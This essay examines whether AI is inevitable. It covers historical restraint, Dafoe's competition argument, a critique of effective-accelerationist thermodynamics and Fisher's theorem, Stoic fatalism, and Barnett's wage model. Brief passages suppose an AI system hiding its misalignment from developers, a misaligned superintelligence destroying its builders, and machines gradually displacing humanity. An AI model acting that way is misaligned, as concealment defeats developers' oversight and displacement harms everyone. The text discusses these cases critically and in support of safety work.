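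AI lacks several of the features that helped societies refuse other technologies. AI Impacts expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, and notes that many people have already built careers on it. Inspectors can recognise a half-built reactor but may be unable to tell a data centre that is training a powerful model from one that is updating a search engine. Restrictions on AI may also need to succeed more often, because a single AI system might endanger everyone, whereas two reactors are about twice as risky as one. The Verfassungsblog essay adds that states more easily abandoned technologies that a single institution controlled, or that needed long development with no profitable products along the way.

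Maas nevertheless thinks people underestimate how often restraint happens, because weapons that nobody built leave few traces. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive dust, even after an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though he says many need much further analysis. That analysis will probably rule some out. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to a preference for petrol engines as more masculine and better suited to touring, but poor batteries are at least as good an explanation.

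### Building something else instead

A society can redirect a technology instead of accepting or refusing it. Drago, who goes through the Mechanize essay section by section, wants people to do this by speeding up the safer options so that they arrive before the dangerous ones or replace them.

He disputes the claim that people merely discover the tech tree by listing inventions that societies ignored or lost. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but not on carts, although the Maya built a paved road more than sixty miles long. Greeks made a mechanical calculator for astronomy in the second century BC, and nobody built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. These examples are strong evidence against a fixed timetable. They are weaker evidence that people can choose, because a society can lose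 a technology without deciding to, as happened with Roman concrete.

Drago's best example of steering is renewable energy. Solar and wind power once cost far more than fossil fuels, but governments subsidised them and investors funded them anyway. As production grew, costs fell with experience, and they can now compete on price. Barnett and colleagues could reply that energy is a field where substitutes make choice possible, but their test treats the supply of substitutes as given, and here people created the substitute on purpose. Similarly, after governments agreed in 1987 to phase out chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, chemical companies developed replacements. Redirecting energy has been much slower, and after decades the world still burns a great deal of coal, oil and gas.

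Drago also cites the Apollo programme and AI itself. The United States reached the Moon long before ordinary commercial incentives would have taken anyone there. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with donors who expected no return, and Google published the design of the transformer, on which today's language models depend, when it might have profited more from keeping it secret. Drago concludes that these choices brought general AI decades closer. If he is right, different choices could have delayed it by decades, but this doesn't show that anyone could have prevented it.

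On full automation, Drago hopes to repeat the success of renewables. He expects people whose jobs are at risk to pay for tools that keep them competitive, such as a personal AI that learns from its user's own knowledge and works only for that user. Such products would have more customers than products for replacing staff, so their makers could improve them faster. He adds that so few people can advance the frontier of AI that they have the power to change its direction. Both arguments have weakened since he made them in 2025. Autonomous agents were unreliable then and are now far more capable, and AI systems do a growing share of AI research. Drago warned that the opportunity could be lost, because people who have lost their incomes cannot fund an alternative. Like Barnett and colleagues, he has a commercial stake in the answer, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, a startup developing personal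 AI of this kind.

Finally, Drago replies that full automation may not be desirable. He quotes Barnett's own estimate, published earlier in 2025, of a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence level within twenty years. Mechanize expects people to live on investments, welfare and charity instead. Drago doubts that governments would keep supporting citizens whose work they no longer needed.

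### Whether humanity can become better at coordinating

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects to a different assumption by Barnett and colleagues, that what humanity has controlled so far shows what it can control. He accepts that humanity is not very coordinated at present, but he thinks its ability to act deliberately has been growing and could continue to do so. A civilisation that could make and carry out joint decisions could choose which technologies to develop. He therefore sees a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who build technology that makes human labour worthless.

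Some evidence suggests that a society's ability to refuse or redirect a technology can change. No international body inspected nuclear facilities in 1945, but one has done so since the early 1960s. AI could help too. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, discussed how in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Two parties to a negotiation could let their AI representatives bargain in isolation and release only the final deal, so that neither side gave away its secrets. He also described a Google DeepMind experiment in which a language model drafted statements of common ground on political questions better than the human mediators the researchers had hired.

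Kulveit's objection shows that past failures of coordination do not prove that future attempts will fail. Whether this helps with AI depends on how soon civilisation learns to act deliberately. If that takes two centuries and the decisive choices about AI come in the next two decades, it will be too late.

### When competition removes the choice

Determinists also reply to Drago and Kulveit that competition between states will defeat whatever most people want. If one country holds back, another can overtake it, and because both know this, neither holds back. Grace reports that people who worry about AI commonly make a version of this argument, in which a slowdown would mostly affect the United States and leave the lead to less careful developers elsewhere.

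Dafoe, who wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism, explains this pressure more precisely. Historians of technology used to argue that technology opens a door but does not force anyone through it. Dafoe agrees, but adds that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". At first each group can ignore a new technology or use it as it likes. Once one group uses it to gain wealth or power, the others have to adopt it or risk losing their resources to that group, even if nobody wants the overall result.

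Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years from the early seventeenth century. They brought the country's gunsmiths under central control and paid them not to make guns. Dafoe exaggerates when he says the Japanese forgot the technology, because they kept and made some matchlocks throughout the period. But Japan's military did fall far behind Western armies. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and demanded that Japan open itself to trade. Within about fifteen years the shogunate had fallen, and the new government set out to learn all it could about Western industry. Dafoe concludes that the Japanese did make a choice, but that it could last only as long as stronger countries left them alone.

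The sea protected Japan for two centuries, but how long a country can abstain also depends on how quickly its rivals pull ahead. A rival whose economy gains 2% a year on the abstaining country's doubles its relative size in 35 years, while one that gains 20% a year does so in less than four. If AI brings the very rapid growth that Barnett and colleagues expect, a country that was alone in refusing it would not be able to abstain for long.

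Dafoe's account also explains why scholars disagree so much about determinism. Those who study particular decisions find people with ideas and interests who could have chosen differently, while those who compare societies over centuries find regular trends that nobody chose. Dafoe thinks both can be right, because competition is rarely visible from day to day but eventually eliminates ways of life that cannot keep up. Determinism is therefore strongest over long periods, among close rivals, and for technologies that bring wealth or military power. It is weaker where a technology matters little to competition or where the threat of conquest has faded. Dafoe thinks military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era, though he notes that governments still act out of fear of losing ground to an adversary.

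The argument from competition has two gaps. First, competition rewards whatever helps a society against its rivals, which may not be good for it in the long run. Dafoe's thesis placed the environment above military and economic rivalry, since a civilisation can defeat its neighbours and still destroy the conditions it depends on. Second, a technology creates competitive pressure only if its owner expects to benefit. Grace argues that if a misaligned superintelligence would probably destroy the people who built it, nobody has a reason to build one, and countries no more need a treaty against it than a treaty against eating sand. This is correct if decision-makers believe in the danger, but a government that puts the chance of disaster at 5% and expects world leadership otherwise may well go ahead.

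### Preventing, delaying and redirecting

Delay has the best record of the three. A regulator held up strep A vaccine trials for about thirty years, and human cloning has not happened a generation after it became feasible. Barnett and colleagues accept that societies can delay a technology, so their disagreement with their critics is about whether a delay is worth having. Grace thinks people often skip this question because they assume a temporary halt is pointless. The pauses and waiting periods proposed for AI in 2026 require only that delay is possible. However, most past delays needed only one government or profession to agree, while delaying AI for long would need rival states to agree. Some past delays were also harmful mistakes, as the strep A case suggests.

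Prevention has worked in particular countries and for technologies whose benefits were slow, widely shared or available by other means. Most states have gone without nuclear weapons, which is the closest thing to a failure of the Mechanize test. But none of these cases shows the whole world permanently giving up a technology that offered its owner a fast and decisive gain. Most of the refusals are less than sixty years old, so it is too early to call them permanent.

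Societies can sometimes redirect a technology. Renewable energy and the replacements for chlorofluorocarbons show that people can create a substitute that the market was not providing if they have money and a clear idea of what they want to avoid. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe says this is hard to repeat because someone has to identify two workable paths before others have committed to one, and then predict the consequences of each. Extra effort may also achieve little if companies would soon have done the same work. He suggests that without researchers motivated by safety, the methods that make today's AI assistants follow instructions might have been delayed by only about two years, because customers do not buy assistants that ignore instructions.

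Dafoe still favours work on AI safety. He advises concentrating on problems that current products give companies no reason to solve, such as an AI system that hides its misalignment from its developers. He compares this to inventing the seatbelt before the car. A seatbelt doesn't require an engine, so engineers could have had it ready when cars first went on sale instead of decades later.

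## The argument from physics and evolution

Competition between states can explain why a society adopts a technology it does not want. Effective accelerationists trace the pressure much further back, to thermodynamics, the physics of heat, work and energy. Verdon and his co-author Bayeslord set out the argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. It has five steps:

1. When an outside source keeps supplying matter with energy, the matter tends to rearrange itself so that it absorbs and dissipates more of that energy. Verdon and Bayeslord call this dissipative adaptation and credit the physicist Jeremy England with the idea.
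2. Life is a case of dissipative adaptation. Organisms capture energy and reproduce, and more organisms capture more energy, so evolution follows from the same principle.
3. Intelligence is the same adaptation on a shorter timescale. An animal that recognises patterns can find new food without waiting for its descendants to evolve.
4. People form larger units, such as companies and states, which compete for resources. Capitalism directs resources to the units that are most useful to civilisation, so it is a form of intelligence too.
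5. People should help this process along, which Verdon and Bayeslord describe as following the "will of the universe".

The argument depends mainly on a claim about probability. Verdon and Bayeslord write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it to more entropy. Free energy is energy that can do useful work. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what an observer can see, and it rises when useful energy turns into waste heat. If the claim were true, we could predict from physics that civilisations would keep getting larger and cleverer, and anyone trying to slow AI would be working against a law of nature.

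### What the Crooks relation compares

Verdon and Bayeslord derive their claim from work by the physicists Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks in the late 1990s. The second law of thermodynamics says that total entropy rises or stays the same. For a few molecules this is true only on average, and entropy sometimes falls for a moment. Crooks, in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and nonequilibrium work relation*, worked out how rare such exceptions are:

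P_F(+ω) / P_R(−ω) = e^ω

Here ω is an amount of entropy, measured in units of Boltzmann's constant. P_F(+ω) is the probability that a process produces that amount, and P_R(−ω) is the probability that the reverse process destroys it.

Crooks gives the example of a gas in a cylinder. Someone pushes a piston in at a steady speed, and in the reverse process pulls it out at the same speed. The entropy production varies from one attempt to the next because the molecules move differently each time. A compression that produces 10 units of entropy is e^10, or about 22,000, times as probable as an expansion that destroys 10 units. Everyday processes involve far more molecules and produce so much entropy that nobody ever sees them run backwards.

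The relation is sound physics. It holds no matter how far the process drives the gas from equilibrium, as long as the surroundings have a constant temperature and the process starts and ends in suitable conditions. *Thermodynamic work in the quantum regime* (2026) reports that experiments have confirmed it in systems ranging from folding RNA to single-electron devices. *Quantum Fluctuation Relations* (2017) describes it as a detailed form of the second law, because it quantifies how much more often a process consumes energy than its reverse releases it.

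But the relation compares a process with its own reversal, not one future with another. It explains why ash and smoke never turn back into a log, but it can't be used to predict whether someone will burn the log or make a chair out of it.

### The minimum cost of a copy

England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, extended this reasoning to things that copy themselves. He compared the probability that one replicator becomes two with the probability that the new copy turns back into the ingredients it came from. Suppose that a replicator makes copies at a rate g and that each copy reverts at a rate δ. In a short time dt, the two probabilities are g × dt and δ × dt. When England divides one by the other, dt cancels, and he obtains:

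Δs_tot ≥ ln(g/δ)

Δs_tot is the total entropy that one act of copying produces, in units of Boltzmann's constant. It includes the heat released and any change in entropy within the system. If a replicator copies itself a million times as fast as its copies revert, then ln(1,000,000) is 13.8, so each act of copying must produce at least 13.8 units. This is very little, since a cell gets about 20 units' worth of free energy from one molecule of ATP, its chemical fuel. Even a ratio of a trillion would require only 27.6 units.

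The formula sets a minimum for the energy dissipated per copy but doesn't limit how fast the copying goes. A replicator that copies itself a million times a year and reverts once a year has the same minimum as one that does both about 32 million times faster. As England himself points out, thermodynamics limits only the ratio of the rates, so net growth can be arbitrarily fast with the same dissipation per copy.

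Accelerationists can draw some support from another form of the result. If durability stays the same, a replicator that dissipates more energy has a higher maximum growth rate. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015), the mathematical physicist David Ruelle's commentary on England's paper, rederives the underlying relation by another method and describes the physical ideas as serious. However, actual growth can be well below the maximum. England calculated that the bacterium *E. coli* produces a little over five times the minimum heat for its growth rate. He added that the second law alone would not stop it from growing dramatically faster for the same heat. The speed of its chemical reactions probably limits its growth much more than the second law does.

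Under the formula, a replicator can also grow while releasing less heat if it is simpler and falls apart sooner, which are not qualities people usually associate with a great civilisation. A durable copy has a low δ, which raises the minimum heat. England gave the example of a small RNA molecule that copies itself in an hour. He estimated that it must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction supplies about 10. DNA is far more stable, so the same reaction would need 16 and could not run at that speed.

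Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts the general physics but argues that England misapplied it. England's derivation of the bound requires a copy to revert to its exact ingredients, but real replicators usually break down into something else. The speed of that separate process has no fixed relation to the energy dissipated in copying. For example, England's figures for RNA use the rate at which water breaks the molecule apart, which is not the reverse of the copying reaction.

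Kolchinsky also shows that a replicator cannot both copy itself and revert to its ingredients at constant rates per individual. If reversion without help from another copy were common enough, the ingredients would also assemble into the replicator without help, and growth would no longer depend on copying. For *E. coli*, he puts the observed death rate into the formula and gets a minimum of 7.6 units, but the bacterium produces about 330 billion. The minimum is too far below the real figure to be useful for predicting how bacteria grow, and it is even less useful for economies.

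### Which future is more likely

England's later work comes closer to supporting Verdon and Bayeslord's argument, because it does compare possible futures. In *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), he and two co-authors argue that driven systems tend to pass through organised states that are unusually good at absorbing and dissipating the energy around them. Because this does not depend on replication or natural selection, it offers some support for the first step of the e/acc argument, that matter can adapt before anything is alive.

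A simplified form of the mathematics shows what else the prediction depends on. Suppose that a system could end up in state A or state B. Applying a relation like Crooks's to each route and dividing gives:

P(A) / P(B) = [R(A) / R(B)] × e^(s_A − s_B)

P(A) is the probability that the system reaches A in a given time, R(A) is the probability that it would return from A to the start in the same time, and s_A is the entropy it releases into its surroundings on the way to A. Accelerationists are interested in the last factor. If the route to A releases 20 more units of entropy than the route to B, that factor alone makes A about 485 million times more likely than B. But if the system is also a trillion times less likely to return from A than from B, the first factor outweighs the last, and A is about 2,000 times less likely than B.

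An obstacle between two states slows change in both directions. Burning paper produces a lot of entropy, yet books last for centuries in libraries full of oxygen because paper has to be heated before it burns. Thermodynamics determines which changes can happen without outside help, but not how fast they happen, so predicting which future will occur also requires knowing the obstacles. A commenter on *the predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that the probability of reversal is practically impossible to estimate except in the simplest systems.

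Verdon has a partial reply. On Manifold, he described intelligence as a way to climb over or punch through barriers, such as the difficulty of nuclear fusion, that hide large rewards. Engineers do find ways past obstacles that would stop unguided matter. But which obstacles they work on depends on what they want and who pays them, and the physics is compatible with many different choices.

England's description of his theory is more cautious than the e/acc version. In a 2015 article that the same commenter quotes, he wrote that dissipation does not always increase over time. A wine glass that resonates with a singer's note absorbs energy extremely well, but the most likely result may be "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet". Near equilibrium, his theory agrees with an older result that systems settle into the state that produces the *least* entropy.

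The theory also applies only to systems that exchange heat with their surroundings and receive energy from outside. The Earth, which receives sunlight, roughly qualifies, but the universe as a whole does not, as the LessWrong essay points out, because as far as anyone knows it has no outside. England's work therefore gives Verdon and Bayeslord no basis for statements about what the universe favours.

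### Fisher's theorem and the case for markets

Verdon and Bayeslord turn from physics to biology to argue that competition works better than central control. They cite the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In their version, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, a measure of how widely its members differ. They conclude that a society should protect variety in its companies, policies and cultures, and that heavy regulation slows progress by reducing that variety.

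A small calculation shows why the theorem is attractive. In an industry with two equally large groups of companies, one growing by 1% a year and the other by 3%, the average growth rate is 2%. The faster group comes to make up more of the industry, so the average rises, at first by 0.01 percentage points a year. If the two groups grow by −1% and 5%, the average still starts at 2%, but the variance is nine times as large and the average at first rises nine times as fast.

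Fisher's theorem is narrower than this use of it. It covers only the part of the change in fitness that natural selection causes by making some genes more common, and only the heritable variation whose effects simply add up. It leaves out changes in the environment, including those the population itself causes. In the first example, suppose that growing congestion cuts every company's growth rate by 0.05 percentage points a year. Selection still adds 0.01, but the average growth rate falls by 0.04. Selection also stops once the faster group has taken over, because no variation remains for it to act on.

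Verdon's main argument for variety is that conditions keep changing. He compares variety to hedging a bet, since nobody knows which companies or ideas will suit the next environment. This argument is reasonable, but Fisher's theorem does not prove it.

Fitness also differs from welfare. In biology, fitness means success in leaving descendants, and a parasite can be very fit while making its host miserable. Verdon unintentionally gives an example from business. He objects to a morality of maximising pleasure because he thinks it leads to slot machines and TikTok, but both spread because they succeeded in the market, so they are very fit by that measure.

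The better arguments for markets in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* do not depend on Fisher or thermodynamics. Verdon and Bayeslord write that planners work with crude models of society, that information degrades on its way up a hierarchy, and that whoever corrupts the top of a centralised system controls all of it. Andreessen makes a similar point about knowledge that no planner can collect. In 2026 Verdon added that even a very intelligent central authority could take in only a limited number of observations. Since little information reaches the top, he thinks only simple instructions should come back down, such as the Federal Reserve's single interest-rate decision. He also thinks governments adapt slowly because, unlike badly run companies, they rarely go out of business.

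These are serious objections to detailed planning of AI research, but they are weaker against simple rules, which Verdon's own example allows. For instance, a rule that every developer must test a model for a particular danger leaves companies free to compete on everything else.

On Manifold, Hsu raised the natural objection that people worried about AI would accept as much variety as possible so long as the risk of a disaster for humanity stayed very low. Verdon replied that they can't have both, because breakthroughs also come from extreme and unpredictable events, so removing the extremes leaves a rigid system that eventually cracks. This claim is too sweeping, since drug trials and aviation rules screen out many of the worst outcomes and, although they hold back some innovation, drug and aircraft makers still produce new products.

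A deeper problem with learning from failure is that the failure might be global. Evolution and markets improve things because failures are separate. When one company goes bankrupt, its rivals learn from it. If an AI system harmed everyone, there would be no rivals left to learn. Verdon uses much the same reasoning against centralisation, since a single world authority controlling the only powerful AI would also be a single point of failure. He prefers to spread AI capabilities widely. That would protect people against one dominant owner, but it would help much less if any of the owners could build a dangerous system.

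### Whether a universal tendency needs help

If physics already drives the universe towards greater civilisations, it is unclear why anyone has to campaign for them. The LessWrong essay compares the supposed tendency with gravity, which a person who falls out of an aeroplane cannot choose to ignore. If people can choose whether to follow the tendency, it cannot be very strong.

Verdon answers that selection removes those who drop out, and he applies this to individuals as well as societies. On Manifold, he claimed that being an accelerationist gives a person a literal evolutionary advantage. Someone who builds useful technology earns money and status, so their ideas and genes are more likely to survive, while a pessimist who retreats to a bunker disappears from the culture.

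This makes the position coherent but changes the argument. In this version, people should accelerate because they will otherwise lose out, and whether they would lose out is a question about economics and military power. Adding thermodynamics does not make the answer more certain. The advice also assumes that faster growth helps a group last longer, which is not always true. An algal bloom, for example, multiplies rapidly, uses up the oxygen in a lake and collapses.

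The bloom also illustrates that a destructive process can dissipate energy as well as a constructive one. A forest fire spreads itself and releases stored energy much faster than the living trees did, and a misaligned AI that covered the planet with power stations and computers would capture far more free energy than people do today. Such an AI would be a success by the measure that Verdon and Bayeslord use.

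An accelerationist can object that a fire soon runs out of fuel, whereas intelligence keeps finding new sources. If the aim is to capture the most energy over time, that is a good reason to prefer a civilisation to a fire. But machines could find new sources too, so the objection gives no reason to prefer a civilisation with people in it to a machine economy that has replaced them.

Black holes are a further problem for anyone who wants to maximise entropy. According to calculations in *the predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a civilisation that used all the energy of the Milky Way would need far longer than the present age of the universe to produce as much entropy as one merger of two modest black holes. If that civilisation prevented the merger by diverting one of them to save an inhabited planet, it would lower future entropy for the rest of its existence, so by the standard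 of entropy production, saving the planet would be a terrible mistake.

This example does not count against Verdon's 2026 position. He now speaks less of producing entropy and more of capturing free energy to persist and grow. He measures progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. Letting two black holes merge does nothing for a civilisation's survival, so he has no reason to favour it. But capturing energy and persisting are also different aims. Bacteria have lasted for billions of years, though each uses very little energy, and a society might survive longer by growing more slowly. Where the two aims conflict, Verdon needs a reason from outside the equations to prefer one over the other.

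### From what happens to what people should do

Even if the physics did predict greater civilisations, it would not follow that people should want them or hurry towards them. The Scottish philosopher David Hume noticed in the eighteenth century that writers often move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. A conclusion about what people ought to do needs at least one premise about what is good, and no measurement of energy or entropy provides one.

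A reader illustrated the point in a comment beneath the e/acc text, imagining a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines because the universe wills that her body return its nutrients to the soil. The doctor's account of the nitrogen cycle may be accurate, but it is no reason to let her die. For most of human history, a large share of children died of natural causes, and hardly anyone concludes that it was wrong to use medicine to prevent such deaths.

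Verdon's first reply is that values themselves evolve. People want their genes and ideas to survive because people without those desires left fewer successors, and he expects values that favour growth to spread in the same way. This prediction might be correct, but it does not show that those values are good, since a cruel ideology could also spread faster than its rivals.

His other reply is that physics offers a more objective standard than human feelings. On Manifold, he argued that suffering is not an objective quantity in physics, and that pleasure and pain are noisy signals of whether an organism is likely to survive. He would therefore measure persistence itself, and he compares this change to giving up the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. He hopes to develop the idea in papers with followers of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who models living things as systems that predict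 their surroundings to keep existing.

Explaining why a feeling evolved does not show that the feeling has no importance of its own. Pain may have evolved because it warned animals of danger, but a patient with a painful, harmless condition still has a good reason to want relief, even though relief won't change her chance of survival. Verdon also has no observation showing that persistence is what makes a life good, whereas astronomers had observations that counted against an Earth-centred universe. He chose persistence as his standard before he measured anything.

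He does not always follow that standard. When Hsu asked him to describe a future in which opponents of AI had won, he imagined a world government using a single AI to control everyone's opinions, and said, "I would rather die than let that outcome happen." He warned that an asteroid could destroy such a world, which is an objection based on persistence. But he also said that "it's no way to live", which is a judgement about the quality of people's lives and would still hold if the regime lasted for a million years.

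The argument supports only a conditional claim. Any society that wants to survive has to capture energy, and one that wants to defend itself against asteroids or cure diseases will need more energy and knowledge than people have now. Most opponents of accelerationism would agree. This supports having enough energy and intelligence for the purposes people choose, but not having as much as possible or getting it as soon as possible.

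### Unconscious intelligence

One e/acc tenet is a response to the worry that consciousness would be lost if machines without experiences took over. Verdon and Bayeslord want consciousness to spread, though not necessarily in biological form. They tell readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligence, which is highly capable but feels nothing, because they think it would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage against conscious minds.

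None of the science they cite supports this. The results of Crooks, England and Fisher concern entropy, copying and fitness, not consciousness. Plants and bacteria are extremely successful, although most scientists doubt that they feel anything. Consciousness could be a handicap if it used energy that an unconscious rival could use for something else.

The only support in the text is the suggestion that consciousness arises naturally once intelligence becomes complex enough. If so, highly intelligent zombies could not exist, and conscious minds would have none to outcompete. If such zombies can exist, then consciousness is not necessary for high intelligence, and Verdon and Bayeslord would have to explain what competitive advantage it adds, which they don't do. In 2026 Verdon said that whether machines are conscious is only now becoming a serious debate, which is hard to reconcile with the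 assurance that nobody needs to worry about the answer.

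## Why an inevitable future might still be bad, or not worth hurrying

Even if full automation is coming whatever anyone now decides, it does not follow that people should hurry it. They would also have to be able to change the date, and an earlier date would have to be better than a later one.

### Whether anyone can move the date

If the date of AI's arrival is as fixed as the arrival itself, nobody can delay it. A legislator who votes for a pause does not keep a cure from any patient, and an engineer who joins Mechanize does not bring one sooner. If people can change the date, delay may do great harm, but then their choices matter. An accelerationist therefore cannot consistently tell supporters of a pause that they are wasting their time and also blame them for deaths that the delay would cause.

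Barnett and colleagues avoid this dilemma by treating only the arrival as fixed, not the date. This position is coherent because an event can be inevitable without its timing being fixed. Everyone dies, for example, but people can do a good deal to affect when, such as by smoking or exercising.

But anyone who takes this position has to argue that a pause would do harm, and can no longer dismiss it as futile. They also concede that people can influence more than the date, because the laws, owners and rivalries that AI will meet change on their own schedules. If governments need until 2035 to agree on how to tax automated companies, full automation in 2032 could produce a very different society from full automation in 2040, even if the machines are the same.

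People can care a great deal about the route to an outcome that nobody could have prevented. *Water Above the Ocean*, a self-described technodeterminist's reply to the Mechanize essay, uses the British Empire as an example. It argues that Britain was bound to lose its colonies because it was too small to keep paying for a distant empire. But the colonies became independent in very different ways. The United States broke away quickly, Canada and Australia gained power gradually, and India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. India still has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours. These examples don't show that slower is better, since the United States did well after a fast and violent break.

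The choice Barnett and colleagues offer, between hastening automation and leaving it to others, also matters less if others are ready to do the same work, because one company then cannot hasten it by much. The case for any one person to work on speeding up a technology therefore gets weaker as the technology becomes more inevitable. If rivals would have built Mechanize's products three months later, the company deserves credit for at most three months of earlier benefits, and an engineer who turns down a job there delays those benefits by even less.

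### The idle argument

Ancient philosophers argued about whether it makes sense to act if the future is fixed. Cicero's *On Fate*, a Roman dialogue from 44 BC, sets out what they called the idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. According to this argument, if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, you won't either way. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor.

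Cicero also reports the answer of Chrysippus, a Stoic who believed in fate. Chrysippus distinguished simple facts, which will come about whatever anyone does, from complex facts, which depend on something else happening. Even if Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he cannot wrestle without an opponent. Similarly, if a patient is fated to recover by calling a doctor, then "calling in a doctor is just as much fated as recovering".

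People can use the idle argument to excuse either despair or complacency about AI. A pessimist might say that campaigning is useless because AI is coming anyway, and an optimist might say that AI will turn out well whether or not anyone tests it for dangers. Chrysippus's answer works against both. Even if a good outcome is certain, it may be certain only because people will do the testing.

AI cannot arrive unless people design chips and train models. The evidence from multiple discovery suggests that no particular person or laboratory is necessary, just as a patient can recover without one particular doctor if others will come. But it doesn't follow that the patient could recover with no doctor at all. Barnett and colleagues write that humanity will develop the same technologies "regardless of what choices we make now". This is probably true if "we" means one company, but it is much harder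 to defend if "we" means every government and AI developer together.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* call Socrates' death on a given date a poor choice for Cicero's example of a simple fact, because the date depended on what Socrates did. That he would die at some time is a better example. The determinist view of AI likewise treats the event as certain and its date as open. But an event's being inevitable is not a reason to hurry it, and if the event is bad, people have good reason to delay it. Everyone is certain to die, and hardly anyone takes that as a reason to die sooner.

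The Stoics thought people should go along with fate willingly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, ancient sources credit them with comparing a human being to a dog tied to a cart, which can trot behind or be dragged but will go where the cart goes. The stream in the Mechanize essay is a similar image. But the Stoics believed that a good god had planned the route, so they had a reason to be content with it. Barnett and colleagues end their essay by saying that little can stop full automation and that "we should be glad". Without a benevolent planner, they need separate evidence that full automation will lead to a good future.

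### Three destinations and one test

Andreessen and Mechanize promise people abundance and longer lives, Verdon and Bayeslord want intelligence to grow in any form, and Land expects capital and machines to become independent of people. These differences are easy to miss while better machines also make people richer. They are easier to see in an imagined case where humans die out and a thriving machine civilisation replaces them.

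Humanity could die out without a war. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which robots enter the workforce in 2030 as legal persons, promising to give their earnings to charity. They soon outperform people at almost every remaining task and become the main consumers as well as the main producers. Stock markets rise because robots are serving other robots. Humans become a minority of voters and lose most of their political power. Suppose that people then gradually lose the land and energy they need to live. They could all die while the economy continues to grow.

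For Andreessen and Mechanize, this outcome should be a disaster, because everything they promise, from medical cures to greater joy, requires living people to benefit from it. Barnett does give moral weight to AI successors in a separate argument about future generations, but he and his colleagues justify Mechanize by its benefits to people.

By the standard in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a future in which machines replace humans could be a success, as long as the machines are conscious. Verdon and Bayeslord call themselves "post-humanists" and think it far too human-centred to accept only futures built around the human form. They argue that human intelligence would never have appeared if every ancestral species had feared new branches of the evolutionary tree. Verdon expects humans and machines to coexist, but if only the amount of intelligence matters, nothing is lost when humans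 disappear, provided that machines replace their intelligence.

The e/acc position reasonably holds that if a machine had experiences and plans of its own, it would be prejudice to dismiss its life as worthless because it runs on silicon. But people can value new minds without accepting their own extinction, just as parents can welcome a child without agreeing to let it kill them. The argument from evolution does not justify human extinction either. Humans benefited from the evolutionary branches that led to them, but those branches did not help the species that died out along the way, and a new branch can grow without destroying the old one.

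Land's account doesn't even require the machines to be conscious. The Foundation for American Innovation essay quotes his description of the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that has to build itself out of its enemy's resources. If humanity is the enemy, a successful invasion might end in human extinction. Land doesn't claim that this would be good for anyone, so his account gives people no reason to hasten it.

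Anyone who wants the future Andreessen describes because it promises to cure disease has the same reason to oppose a future in which the patients no longer exist. The Foundation for American Innovation essay makes a related point about measures of order and complexity. AIs could arrange every atom in the solar system into one intricate crystal. The crystal would be extraordinarily improbable and orderly, but someone would still have to explain what purpose it served.

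### The case for full automation

In their best-known essay, Barnett and colleagues devote only about 175 words, roughly a tenth of the text, to whether full automation is desirable. The only drawback they discuss there is that human labour would lose its relevance. *Water Above the Ocean* criticizes this part for offering possibilities without evidence.

They made a much fuller case two weeks later. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, begin by accepting that full automation will make wages collapse, possibly to less than a person needs to stay alive. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, had already explained why with a standard model of the economy:

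Y = A × L^a × K^b

Y is total output, A is the level of technology, L is the amount of labour and K is the amount of capital, such as buildings and machinery. The exponents a and b describe how strongly output responds to each. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more unit of labour:

wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b

Machines that can do any job are in effect additional workers. Suppose a, the exponent on labour in the production function, is 0.6 and b, the exponent on capital, is 0.3, and AI makes the supply of labour 100 times larger. If nothing else changes, wages fall to 16% of their old level. If capital also becomes 100 times larger, they fall only to 63%, and a 58% improvement in technology would then bring them back to their old level. Barnett therefore thinks wages could rise for many years after AGI. He expects them to fall eventually, because innovation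 has physical limits and the supply of land is fixed. He puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence within a century at two in three.

In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers starved and the resulting labor shortage raised pay. Machines remove this floor if running them costs less than keeping a human alive. Economists often object that people will always have a comparative advantage, meaning some task at which they are least bad relative to machines. Barnett agrees, but points out that this guarantees people work, not enough pay to cover their food.

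In *Life after work*, Barnett and colleagues argue that people can prosper without wages. They compare the coming change to the decline of child labour. Poor farming families needed their children to work from as young as five. Once machines made those families richer, they could afford to send the children to school, and governments later outlawed most child labour. Rich countries also raised public social spending from less than a tenth of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35% today. Much of this money goes to people who do no paid work, such as pensioners and disabled people.

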